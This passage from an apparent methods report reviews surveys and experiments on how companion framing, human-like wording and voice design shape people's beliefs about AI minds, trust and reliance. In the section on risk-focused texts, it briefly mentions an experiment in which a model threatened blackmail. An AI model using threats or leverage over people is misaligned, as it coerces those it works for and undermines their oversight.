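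The two rows from Pauketat and colleagues show how much the choice of sample matters. They gave the same questionnaire to one sample recruited through the polling company Ipsos and another recruited through Prolific, a website many researchers use to find participants. Both samples roughly matched the census on age, sex and region, but 64% of the Prolific sample had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. The Prolific sample also saw less mind in AI, and differences in demographics and experience did not explain why. An assessor who took the Ipsos figure as a baseline and then surveyed a campaign's audience on Prolific could conclude that the campaign had reduced belief in sentient AI by six points, even if it had no effect.

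### A year of metaphors

The largest study of metaphors for AI is Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), *From tools to thieves*. From May 2023 to August 2024 they recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific, skipping four months because of technical problems. They asked each person "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had them complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". After removing answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped metaphors with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

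The most common types of metaphor compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Assistants and robots made up 8% each. Only 2% compared AI to a friend, about 1% to a god and 0.5% to a thief. Two years into the chatbot boom, most people did not spontaneously describe AI in the terms used by companies selling AI companions.

To measure human-likeness, Cheng and colleagues used AnthroScore and counted the share of metaphors that scored above zero. For warmth, they used a language model that converts a text *m* into a list of numbers, *e*(*m*), which represents its meaning. They averaged these numbers over a set of warm words, subtracted the average for cold words, and measured how closely each metaphor pointed in the resulting direction:

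warmth(*m*) = cos(*e*(*m*), average of warm words − average of cold words)

The result lies between −1 and 1. They measured competence in the same way, with words for competence and incompetence.

Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People more often compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines. The warmth figure is a change in an average score, so it does not mean that 41% more people found AI warm. Some individual answers also received odd scores, such as a positive warmth score for "It grinds my gears" and a negative one for "Like an imaginary friend". Errors like these may partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but an assessor should not use the method on a few dozen customers without reading what they wrote.

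The metaphors also helped predict trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and frequency of AI use together explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Adding the type of metaphor and its scores raised this to 21%. Warmth and competence predicted trust about as strongly as frequency of use did, while human-likeness was a weaker predictor. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, although "thief" is as human a metaphor as "friend". Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men did but trusted AI less. Marketing that makes a product seem more human may therefore not increase trust unless it also makes the product seem kind or capable.

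Cheng and colleagues warn against treating these links as causal. A warm view of AI may lead to trust, or people who already trust AI may choose warm metaphors. Participants also gave a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so writing one such as "a wise old friend" could have affected their answers.

### Expected and actual abilities

National surveys contain less about what people expect AI to be able to do. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked its closest question only of people who don't use chatbots. In *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 45% of non-users said distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major reason for not using them, and another 30% said it was a minor one. Among chatbot users, 42% said they used them to get medical advice. The survey can't show whether either group is right, because Pew didn't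 ask how often people expected chatbots to be wrong, or on what kinds of question.

An assessor also needs to know what the products can do, and in December 2026 their abilities are very uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) list recent successes, including a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked progress on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem about how fluids flow. They then test 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

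The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Questions about what is in a picture produced 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so their figures probably overstate how often models fail on everyday easy questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

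A customer can underrate a product at one task and overrate it at another. Ruth, an imaginary customer, has read that chatbots only predict the next word, so she expects hers to solve a hard algebra problem 30 times out of 100. She also expects it to count the tablets in a photo of her pill organiser correctly every time, because a child could do it. An assessor runs each task 100 times, and the chatbot gets the algebra right 95 times and the tablets right 85 times. Ruth has underrated it by 65 points on algebra and overrated it by 15 on the tablets. Averaging the two errors would suggest that she underrates AI by 25 points and needs more encouragement to trust it, even though her smaller error, trusting the tablet count too much, could make her take the wrong dose.

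An advert that praised the chatbot's mathematics would make Ruth's beliefs about algebra more accurate, but would leave her beliefs about tablets unchanged or make her even more confident in them. A rise in expectations after a campaign is therefore not in itself evidence of harm. The assessor has to compare expectations with performance on each task, using the product on sale rather than the best model available. Kelly and colleagues chart results for 12 models, and the share of questions that a model got right every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so the same belief could be nearly correct for one app and badly wrong for another that looks just like it.

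### Concern about AI and use as a companion

Pew's standard question on concern is whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The most recent shift was among young adults. According to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, up from 39% in 2024.

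Pew's figure is a poor baseline for how risky people think a particular product is. In the June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, but someone can worry about that and still think a talking pendant is harmless. A company's reassuring campaign could also change many people's view of its own product without affecting Pew's figure.

Estimates of how many people use AI as a companion depend heavily on age and wording. Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% said they had used AI as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though loneliness could be why they turned to it. Young Life, a Christian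 youth organisation, ran a survey in 11 countries and found a similar share, just over a third. Most of them said it was easier to open up to the software than to certain friends or family members (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*).

In Pew's February survey, only 4% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship, while 10% said they used them for emotional support or advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) puts the share of adult internet users with significant emotional or social uses of AI at 27%. Some people who tell a chatbot about a bad day at work would probably not call that companionship. A campaign can also change what people are willing to call a companion, so an assessor studying the effect of companion framing should ask about specific behaviour,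 such as how often someone tells the app about their feelings.

### Why surveys cannot show that marketing caused a belief

Matching a survey trend to the dates of product launches can't by itself show that marketing changed what people believe. Cheng and colleagues recorded a clear rise in warm, human-like metaphors for AI during a period that included the GPT-4o demo and Altman's "her" post, but they have no data for May, June or July 2024, the month of the launch and the two after it. Even with complete data, there would be other possible explanations for the rise. Pew found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 40% in August 2024. Many people were also trying a chatbot for the first time, and the products became more fluent. Any of these changes could make "assistant" seem a better metaphor than "search engine", even if nobody had seen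 an advert.

A flat trend is just as hard to interpret. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and every reading since has been between 50% and 52%. Friend's posters and Amazon's Super Bowl advert appeared during the flat period. They may have had no effect on general concern, or reassuring adverts may have lowered it while alarming news raised it.

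Films have had decades to shape what people think of AI. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) mentions *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* among the answers. If an advert refers to such a film, a survey can't separate the film's influence from the advert's.

Comparing users of a product with non-users also can't show whether using it changed their beliefs. The frequent ChatGPT users in Colombatto and Fleming's study may have come to see it as conscious by talking to it, or people already inclined to see it that way may have enjoyed it more and used it more.

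The effect of marketing on beliefs is easier to measure when a campaign is local. An assessor could have surveyed New Yorkers and residents of similar cities before and after Friend's posters appeared, then subtracted the change elsewhere from the change in New York. This would remove the influence of national news and of any product update that reached every city equally, but not that of the local press coverage and graffiti that the campaign provoked. Existing national polls include too few New Yorkers for this comparison. New York City has about one-fortieth of the US population, so a survey of 5,119 people would include roughly 130 New Yorkers. The margin of error for that group would be about nine percentage points, so the poll could detect only a large change in opinion.

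## Testing what words and companion messages change

An experiment can separate a campaign's effect from the effects of news, films and product updates because the researcher randomly chooses who sees the message. Those other influences reach every group alike, so if the groups' beliefs differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. Experiments that changed only the wording of a description of AI have mostly found little effect, but those that presented AI as a companion, or as having feelings or motives, have changed what people believe about its mind.

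### The basic experiment

To test Replika's slogan, an assessor could recruit several hundred people and randomly show each of them either "the AI companion who cares" or a plainer line such as "the AI chatbot app". Random assignment spreads lonely people, enthusiasts and sceptics evenly across both groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The two lines should differ only in the feature under test. If the assessor used a page of technical specifications instead of the plainer line, its readers might get bored, and nobody could tell whether the word "cares" had made the difference.

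The assessor also has to choose what the control groups see. A careful experiment includes one group that sees no message, to provide a baseline, and another that sees a plain description of the same product, to show what the public would believe after reading any description of it.

The simplest design measures beliefs once, after the message. A more precise one measures them before and after, and compares the changes:

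effect = (after − before, human-like message) − (after − before, plain message)

In *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate AI's impact on society before and after reading a text about language models, written in either human-like or plain language. On a five-point scale where higher is more positive, the average rose from 2.20 to 2.33 among readers of the human-like text and from 1.84 to 1.97 among readers of the plain text. Both averages rose by 0.13, so the estimated effect of the wording, which is the difference between the two rises, was zero. A researcher who compared only the later ratings might have concluded that human-like wording makes people like AI more.

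The comparison group is just as important. Among people who read a human-like text about recommendation systems, agreement that humans could lose control of AI fell by 0.75 points, but it also fell by 0.69 among readers of the plain text. The wording can therefore account for only the 0.06-point difference. For both groups, the questions changed between the two measurements. The first set included whether AI can influence people's opinions, and the second included whether humans might become unable to turn advanced systems off, which is harder to agree with.

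### Changing the words but not the content

Hou and colleagues ran the largest of the experiments that changed only wording and measured beliefs before and after. Between January and May 2026 they used Prolific to recruit Americans without a background in computing. Each person answered questions, read a packet of three articles and answered questions again. Some packets described large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others described recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on services such as Netflix. The articles were edited extracts from real explainers, news features and company publications, including OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model.

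For each technology, the researchers prepared a human-like version and a plain version with the same content. In the plain version, they replaced verbs associated with people, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also rewrote sentences in which the model performs a task so that people use the model to perform it. In one human-like article, the wording was that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", which the plain version replaced with "the mechanisms behind them".

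The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine answers right on a reading test, which left 815 people. Of these, 175 had read the human-like text about language models and 162 had read the plain one. Another 191 and 190 had read the two texts about recommendation systems, and the remaining 97 had read a packet about the dangers of AI.

The questions produced thirteen outcomes. Three concerned how much responsibility the user, the developer and the AI bear when AI causes harm. Three concerned whether humans could lose control of AI, whether testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. Six were about AI replacing people: whether it will match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether participants would prefer AI doctors and teachers to human ones, whether AI will put experts out of work, and whether it can substitute for human interaction. The last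 outcome combined those six. None of the questions covered whether AI can think or feel.

### What the Bayes factors show

An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't tell whether there is no effect or the study was too small to find one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. One explanation is that wording makes no difference. The other is that it makes some difference, in either direction, with small differences more likely than large ones. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

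BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is an effect

A Bayes factor of 8 means the data are eight times as likely if wording has no effect as if it has one. Hou and colleagues treat values above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect and values above 10 as strong evidence. Values between one-third and 3 are inconclusive, and values below one-third favour an effect. The probability that there is no effect depends on both the Bayes factor and what someone believed beforehand. A reader who started at fifty-fifty and saw a Bayes factor of 8 would end up about 89% sure there was no effect.

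| Outcome | BF₀₁, both technologies combined | BF₀₁, language models only |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.67 | 2.64 |
| Responsibility of the developer | 6.36 | 4.91 |
| Responsibility of the AI | 7.32 | 2.82 |
| Humans losing control | 7.14 | 1.94 |
| AI as good as doctors | 4.93 | 2.05 |
| Preferring AI to doctors | 6.19 | 6.72 |
| AI as good as teachers | 1.78 | 0.63 |
| Preferring AI to teachers | 5.87 | 3.68 |
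| AI replacing experts | 4.90 | 4.35 |
| AI replacing human interaction | 3.82 | 2.44 |
| The six replacement questions combined | 9.17 | 3.28 |
| Safety testing | 7.96 | 3.08 |
| Impact on society | 8.21 | 6.64 |

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on one. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes and leaned towards an effect on only one, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. The share who expected this rose by about four percentage points among readers of the human-like text and fell by about one among readers of the plain text. This evidence is weak, and one such result among thirteen outcomes is unsurprising. For recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect on ten outcomes and was inconclusive on three.

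These verdicts depend partly on how large an effect the researchers expected. They described the expected size with a bell curve centred on zero, whose spread, τ, they set at one-eighth of the width of each scale, or 0.5 points on the five-point questions. When the estimated difference is zero and its standard error is *s*, the Bayes factor reduces to

BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/*s*²)

For language models' impact on society, the published results imply a standard error of about 0.076. The formula gives 6.6 with τ = 0.5, but only 3.4 with τ = 0.25 from the same data. With the smaller τ, the explanation that wording matters predicts smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from no effect. When Hou and colleagues halved τ for every outcome, the number of outcomes favouring no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. No outcome switched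 to favouring an effect. The study is therefore good evidence against large effects of wording, but much weaker evidence against small ones.

Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation in their own words, before and after reading. A language model counted the human-like phrases and found 92% of those that the researchers had marked by hand. Among participants who read about language models, those who had read several pages about what models think and understand were no more inclined to use such phrases than those who had read the plain version. The data were 18 times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did.

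### How small an effect the study could miss

A sample-size calculation makes "small" more precise. Researchers commonly want a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest effect that meets this standard is approximately

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

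The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The result, *d*, is in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores typically vary. Each score in this study is a person's change between the two surveys.

With the technologies combined, 366 people read human-like texts and 352 read plain ones, so the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is *d* = 2.8 × √(1/366 + 1/352), or about 0.21 standard deviations. For language models alone, with groups of 175 and 162, it is about 0.31, or roughly 0.2 points on the five-point scale for the question about AI's impact on society. Hou and colleagues could easily have missed smaller effects, as they acknowledge.

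An assessor who wants to detect a smaller effect can solve the formula for sample size. With two equal groups, each needs 2 × (2.8/*d*)² people, so halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires 392 people in each group, while detecting an effect of 0.1 requires 1,568, or more than 3,000 altogether.

Whether an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is worth finding depends on the size of the audience. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 17% of people answered "yes" when asked whether sentient AI exists. If belief in AI sentience follows a bell curve and those people are the most convinced, a campaign that moved everybody by 0.1 standard deviations would raise that share to almost 20%. In an audience of a million, more than 25,000 additional people would answer "yes", even though nobody would notice the change in a single person.

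### The text that did change views

People's views did change after they read the packet about the dangers of AI, so the flat results did not come from readers ignoring everything. The packet's articles compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons and described an experiment in which a model threatened blackmail. After reading them, people's rating of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. The data on impact were about 147,000 times as likely if the ratings had changed as if they had not, and for safety testing the figure was 37.

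Hou and colleagues tested whether these changes differed from zero, not whether they differed between groups. Ratings of AI's impact and of safety testing rose slightly in all four other groups, so the risk-focused text probably lowered them by more than the measured falls. Agreement that humans could lose control fell by 0.14 in the risk group, which the researchers classed as inconclusive. But it fell by an average of 0.54 in the other groups, which faced the same harder questions afterwards. Relative to those groups, readers of the risk-focused text ended up about 0.4 points more worried about losing control.

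Hou and colleagues reasonably suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, which is encouraging for anyone writing a public warning. But the experiment can't show which part of the risk-focused articles changed people's views, because they differed from the others in subject, tone and sources. It also produced no reliable evidence that frightening articles make people describe AI in more human terms. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for such an effect "strong", but its Bayes factor of 2.7 is below their own threshold of 3.

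### Earlier tests of wording

Two earlier studies, which measured trust and acceptance, also found that wording had little effect. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote short pitches for 16 imaginary products, in eight pairs such as two drones or two online health services. They showed 954 people each pair with a human-like description of one product and a plain description of the other. They asked some people which product they would trust more for their own use, some which would give its users better output, and some both questions. People said they would personally trust the product with the human-like description more 2,544 times and the other product 2,441 times (51% to 49%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

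Preferences were split almost evenly overall but varied between products. People tended to prefer the human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. For two legal products, they preferred the plain description of one and the human-like description of the other. Inie and colleagues then swapped the kinds of human-like language between products, and people still preferred the human-like descriptions of personal assistants, so the product may matter more than the particular verb. But with so many comparisons, a few could reach statistical significance by chance.

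Forcing people to choose can also produce answers that reveal little about the wording. Many participants explained that they had picked the lesser of two evils, for example by trusting AI to transport goods but not passengers. A few did not recognise the plain descriptions as describing the same kind of technology, so an assessor should check whether people understand the control message.

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked about three driving scenarios and about the technology in general. The label did not change how much people blamed the AI, how accountable they held it or how confident they would feel using it. The groups differed on two of the eight general questions. People in the "trustworthy" group were more likely to agree that learning to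 use the technology would be easy and that it cares about our well-being.

The result for ease of use was barely significant and would not remain so after a standard correction for asking eight questions. The result for caring would remain significant, but the word "trustworthy" may not have caused it. Dorsch and Deroy point out that the guidelines for that group said trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", and reading this may have led participants to agree somewhat more that the system cared about them.

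A smaller study did find a fragile effect of grammar. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a system whose medical advice put people in hospital. In one version Dr. A.I. recommended a dangerous cure, and in the other the company's system generated the recommendation. The average responsibility given to the AI was almost identical, at 50 and 49 on a scale from 1 to 100. But students with little experience of AI gave it more responsibility when the wording presented it as the one acting, while experienced students did not.

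Companies might like customers to blame the product instead of its maker, and in Petersen and Almor's statistical model, the version with an active AI did reduce the company's responsibility. Yet the company's raw average was slightly higher in that version, 72 against 69, so the finding depends on how the model accounts for experience. The stories also differed in more than grammar, since only the version with an active AI included the statement that it had "made an error". Whether novices respond more strongly to wording is worth testing in a larger sample, especially since Hou and colleagues also measured responsibility and found no average effect.

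### Presenting language models as companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied far more than the verbs. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos had the same narrator and similar introductions, conclusions and graphics. One presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools and gave advice on using them. The third presented them as companions and was inspired by real examples, including Replika's "the AI companion who cares".

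Afterwards, participants rated how capable language models were of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Companion viewers gave an average rating of 2.76, and everyone else gave 2.40. The difference is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, judging from the published margins of error. If wording had had an effect that large on the outcomes Hou and colleagues measured, they would probably have detected it.

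| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other groups combined |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness, as a single question | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by the same amount, about half a point, but from very different starting points. Even after a narrator told viewers that talking to a language model is "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you", they rated its emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale, at 2.15 on average. Most viewers evidently did not take the message at face value, though that average could include a few who did.

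Although companion viewers believed language models had more of a mind, they trusted the models' outputs less than tool viewers did, rating their trust at 4.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.77. Tool and machine viewers were more confident than people who saw no video that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. A company that wants customers to trust its product's answers might therefore do better to explain what the product is useful for than to call it a friend.

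Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings of what language models can do, even though the videos as a whole did not raise those ratings. A no-video group is therefore not enough as a control. If Chen and colleagues had compared the companion video only with no video, they might have attributed an increase in confidence to the companion message when any of the videos would have produced it.

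The ratings may partly reflect compliance rather than belief. The instructions asked viewers to answer from their prior experience and from what they had "just learned in the video". Someone who privately doubted that a chatbot could understand people might have raised a rating because the video had just said it could and the survey seemed to treat that claim as something learned. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, so viewers were doing more than repeating individual statements. They could still have been going along with the video's overall message. A survey a week later that did not mention the video would better test whether people had changed their minds.

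### Effects on reliance

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. With each question they saw an answer from Theta, an imaginary language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half also contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that diving was possible and then that the authorities had banned it. The researchers measured reliance by how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

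The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it did not noticeably change reliance. Participants agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.8% with no video, 75.1% after the machine video and 74.4% after the tool video. These differences are well within what chance would produce. Presenting a product as a caring friend can apparently change what people believe about its mind without making them more willing to accept its answers, at least on trivia.

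The machine video had a more specific effect. Its viewers did not rely on Theta less overall, but they reacted more strongly when it contradicted itself. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its self-contradictory ones. Among machine viewers, the figures were 87% and 57%. The video's explanation that the answers came from predicting words may have caused this difference, but the experiment did not test that. It also did not show that the video helped people spot errors that had no visible sign. People agreed with Theta slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right, perhaps because the wrong answers matched their own misconceptions.

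Using Theta also weakened part of the companion message's effect. Participants completed the questions and the ratings in random order, so some rated Theta before using it. Among companion viewers, the average rating of cognitive capacities was 5.83 for those who had not yet used Theta and 5.41 for those who had. A similar drop occurred among tool viewers. Ratings of emotional capacities did not fall. Contradictory trivia answers are evidence about whether a system can reason, but hardly about whether it has feelings. The first day of use may therefore correct an advert's claims about competence but not its claims about caring.

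That interpretation needs some caution. When the researchers combined all the groups, using Theta had no reliable effect on the ratings. The drops appeared only when they examined the videos separately. Theta also contradicted itself in half its answers, which real products seldom do. Someone who sees a companion advert and then gets eight good answers might rate the product's abilities even higher.

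*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment on claims about motives. The researchers told some people that a conversational AI had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives and others that it had none. Everyone then talked to the same AI. People who perceived a caring motive rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

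However, the researchers could randomly assign only the statement, not whether people believed it. Some people may have ignored the statement, enjoyed the conversation and concluded that the AI must care. Comparing people by the motives they perceived mixes them with those the statement persuaded, so an assessor should always compare the groups as assigned. The results also seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that people shown AI as a companion trusted its outputs less than people shown it as a tool. But trust in a conversation partner probably includes warmth, while trust in a language model's results depends more on accuracy.

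### Why the results differ

At least three differences between the studies could explain why Hou and colleagues found so little and Chen and colleagues found a clear effect. Hou changed only the wording of the claims, used text, and asked about AI's place in society, while Chen changed the claims themselves, used video, and asked about AI's mind. Two other sets of experiments help to separate these explanations.

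*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 2,702 people. The experiments described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient increased people's belief that it could think and feel more than describing it as autonomous did, but autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), people read about an AI described either as an artist's tool or as an artist. Those who read about an AI artist saw it as more human-like and gave it more of the responsibility.

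| Experiment | What differed between the groups | Format | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Wording, with the same content | Text | Almost nothing, but no question about minds |
| Inie and colleagues | Wording, with the same features | Text | No overall preference |
| Dorsch and Deroy | A label and the guidelines explaining it | Text | Mainly the belief that the AI cares |
| Petersen and Almor | Who acts, with small changes of content | Text | Responsibility, among novices |
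| *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* | The claim that AI is an artist or a tool | Text | Human-likeness and responsibility |
| Pauketat and colleagues | The claim that AI is sentient or autonomous | Text | Mind attribution and sense of threat |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | The claim that AI has certain motives | Introduction before a conversation | Trust and perceived empathy, by perceived motive |
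| Chen and colleagues | The claim that AI is a companion, tool or machine | Video | Mind attribution, but not overall reliance |

A short written description was enough to change mind attribution in the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, so video can't be the whole explanation. Hou's risk-focused text also changed people's views without any pictures. Video may still make a companion message stronger. Chen's companion video showed the language model as a robot figure, while the other two videos showed it as a box labelled "LLM". None of these experiments presented the same companion message as both text and video, so they can't show how much the robot contributed.

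The difference in claims fits the evidence best. Changing "the model thinks about the problem" to "the model processes the problem" tells a reader much the same thing about what the product does. Calling a language model a friend who truly cares adds a claim that the machine video does not make in any wording. The coding record helps to distinguish new claims from new wording. If a rewrite leaves its list of implied statements unchanged, only the wording has changed. The boundary is not sharp, though, because some readers take "understands" as a figure of speech and others as a fact about the system.

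Hou's questions could miss a change in beliefs about AI minds. A person could read that models think, come to believe this more firmly, and keep the same opinion about teachers' jobs. Chen's results show that such a difference is possible, since the companion video raised mind attribution without raising reliance. The experiments with human-like wording therefore don't establish that the wording leaves beliefs about minds unchanged. The closest evidence is Hou's writing task, in which human-like texts about language models did not lead to more human-like descriptions, but people can describe a chatbot plainly and still believe that it has feelings.

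An assessor could settle the matter by testing wording and claims together. Each of four groups would read a different description of an app, in human-like or plain language and with or without a claim that the app cares about its users. Everyone would then answer the same questions about the app's mind and about AI in society. By the earlier formula, 784 people in total would be enough to detect an overall effect of wording of 0.2 standard deviations. Testing whether wording matters more when the description also includes the claim about caring would take about four times as many people, for a difference of the same size. The larger sample needed may explain why researchers tend to test one thing at a time.

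### From experiments to a real campaign

None of these experiments tested a real advertising campaign, so an assessor can't apply Chen's difference of 0.36 points to everyone who walked past a Friend poster. Chen's participants could not leave the page until each part of the video had finished, and Hou's had to pass a reading test, while most people give an advert a few seconds. That extra attention would make the experiments overstate a campaign's effect. But participants saw their message only once, and a commuter may pass the same slogan twice a day for weeks, which would make the experiments understate the effect. The published results don't show which bias is larger.

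The source of the message may also matter. People know that an advertiser wants their money, so they may discount "truly cares" on a company's billboard but accept it from the narrator of an educational video. Campaigns also provoke replies, such as the graffiti on Friend's posters, while participants in an experiment hear only one side. The participants were mostly American adults who take surveys online. A companion product may attract lonelier people, who, according to the three-factor theory, should respond more strongly.

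Some of these gaps are easy to close. An assessor can compare the actual advert with a version that leaves out the companion line, and recruit people who resemble the product's customers. The survey should ask about the mind, abilities and risks of that particular product, and should not tell people to answer from what they have just learned. If the company cooperates, it can randomly choose which version each online customer sees and invite both groups to answer a survey a week later, after they have encountered other adverts, news and conversations as usual.

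## Testing what voices, names and personalities change

Customers also form beliefs about a product from its voice, name and manner. To measure the effect of these features, researchers give everyone the same description of the product and randomly assign them to different versions of it. In these experiments, speech and a friendly manner usually make a chatbot seem a little more human but have had little effect on overall trust.

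### Separating features that arrive together

Companies rarely change one feature at a time. According to OpenAI's launch page, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), ChatGPT's earlier voice mode took an average of 2.8 seconds to reply with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, while GPT-4o took 0.32 seconds. GPT-4o could also laugh, sing and pick up a speaker's tone, which the old mode lost when it turned speech into text. Suppose an assessor had surveyed voice users before and after the change and found that more of them now believed ChatGPT understood their feelings. The assessor could not tell from this result whether the quick replies or the laughter had persuaded them, or whether they had correctly noticed that the product could now detect an upset voice.

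An experiment can vary the features separately, as long as everything else stays the same.

| Feature | Versions to compare | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Text alone, or text with a voice reading it aloud | The words |
| Expressiveness | A neutral or an expressive voice | The words and the speaker's apparent age and sex |
| First-person speech | "I found" or "the system found" | The rest of the answer |
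| Name and picture | A human name and face, or a product label and a robot icon | The replies |
| Reply speed | A human-like or a machine-like delay | The quality of the replies |
| Warmth | A friendly or a matter-of-fact manner | The information and advice |

Even a feature as simple as reply speed has different effects in text and voice. Slowing down a text chatbot can make it seem more human, since people take time to type, but a voice assistant seems more human when it replies sooner.

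The table allows three modes (text, neutral voice and expressive voice) and two versions of each of the other four features, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible products. The assessor needs only a small group for each one. If half the participants use a product with a human name, and the other features are spread evenly across both halves, comparing the halves isolates the effect of the name. The 784 people needed to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would still be enough, although only about 16 would use each product.

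An assessor interested in only one feature can hold the others constant. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, a 2026 experiment on how a robot responds to people, the researchers used the robot's built-in synthetic voice, partly so that a human-like one would not affect trust. An assessor can also test more than two levels of a feature. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) describes an experiment with minimal, medium and maximal warmth, which can show whether a little warmth works as well as a lot.

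### A chatbot in ten countries

For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues ran two studies with 3,500 people in total. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for four to five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told them it was a chatbot and instructed the model not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, 68% placed the chatbot on the human-like side of a five-point scale, while 90% rated it intelligent, 78% empathetic and 75% conscious.

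The figure for consciousness is surprisingly high, given that the median American in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues saw only a 5% chance that AI had subjective experience. But when participants described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Many more mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%), the speed of its replies (22.5%) and its authenticity (18.4%). Some people who chose a high number for "conscious" may have meant only that the chatbot seemed alert and attentive.

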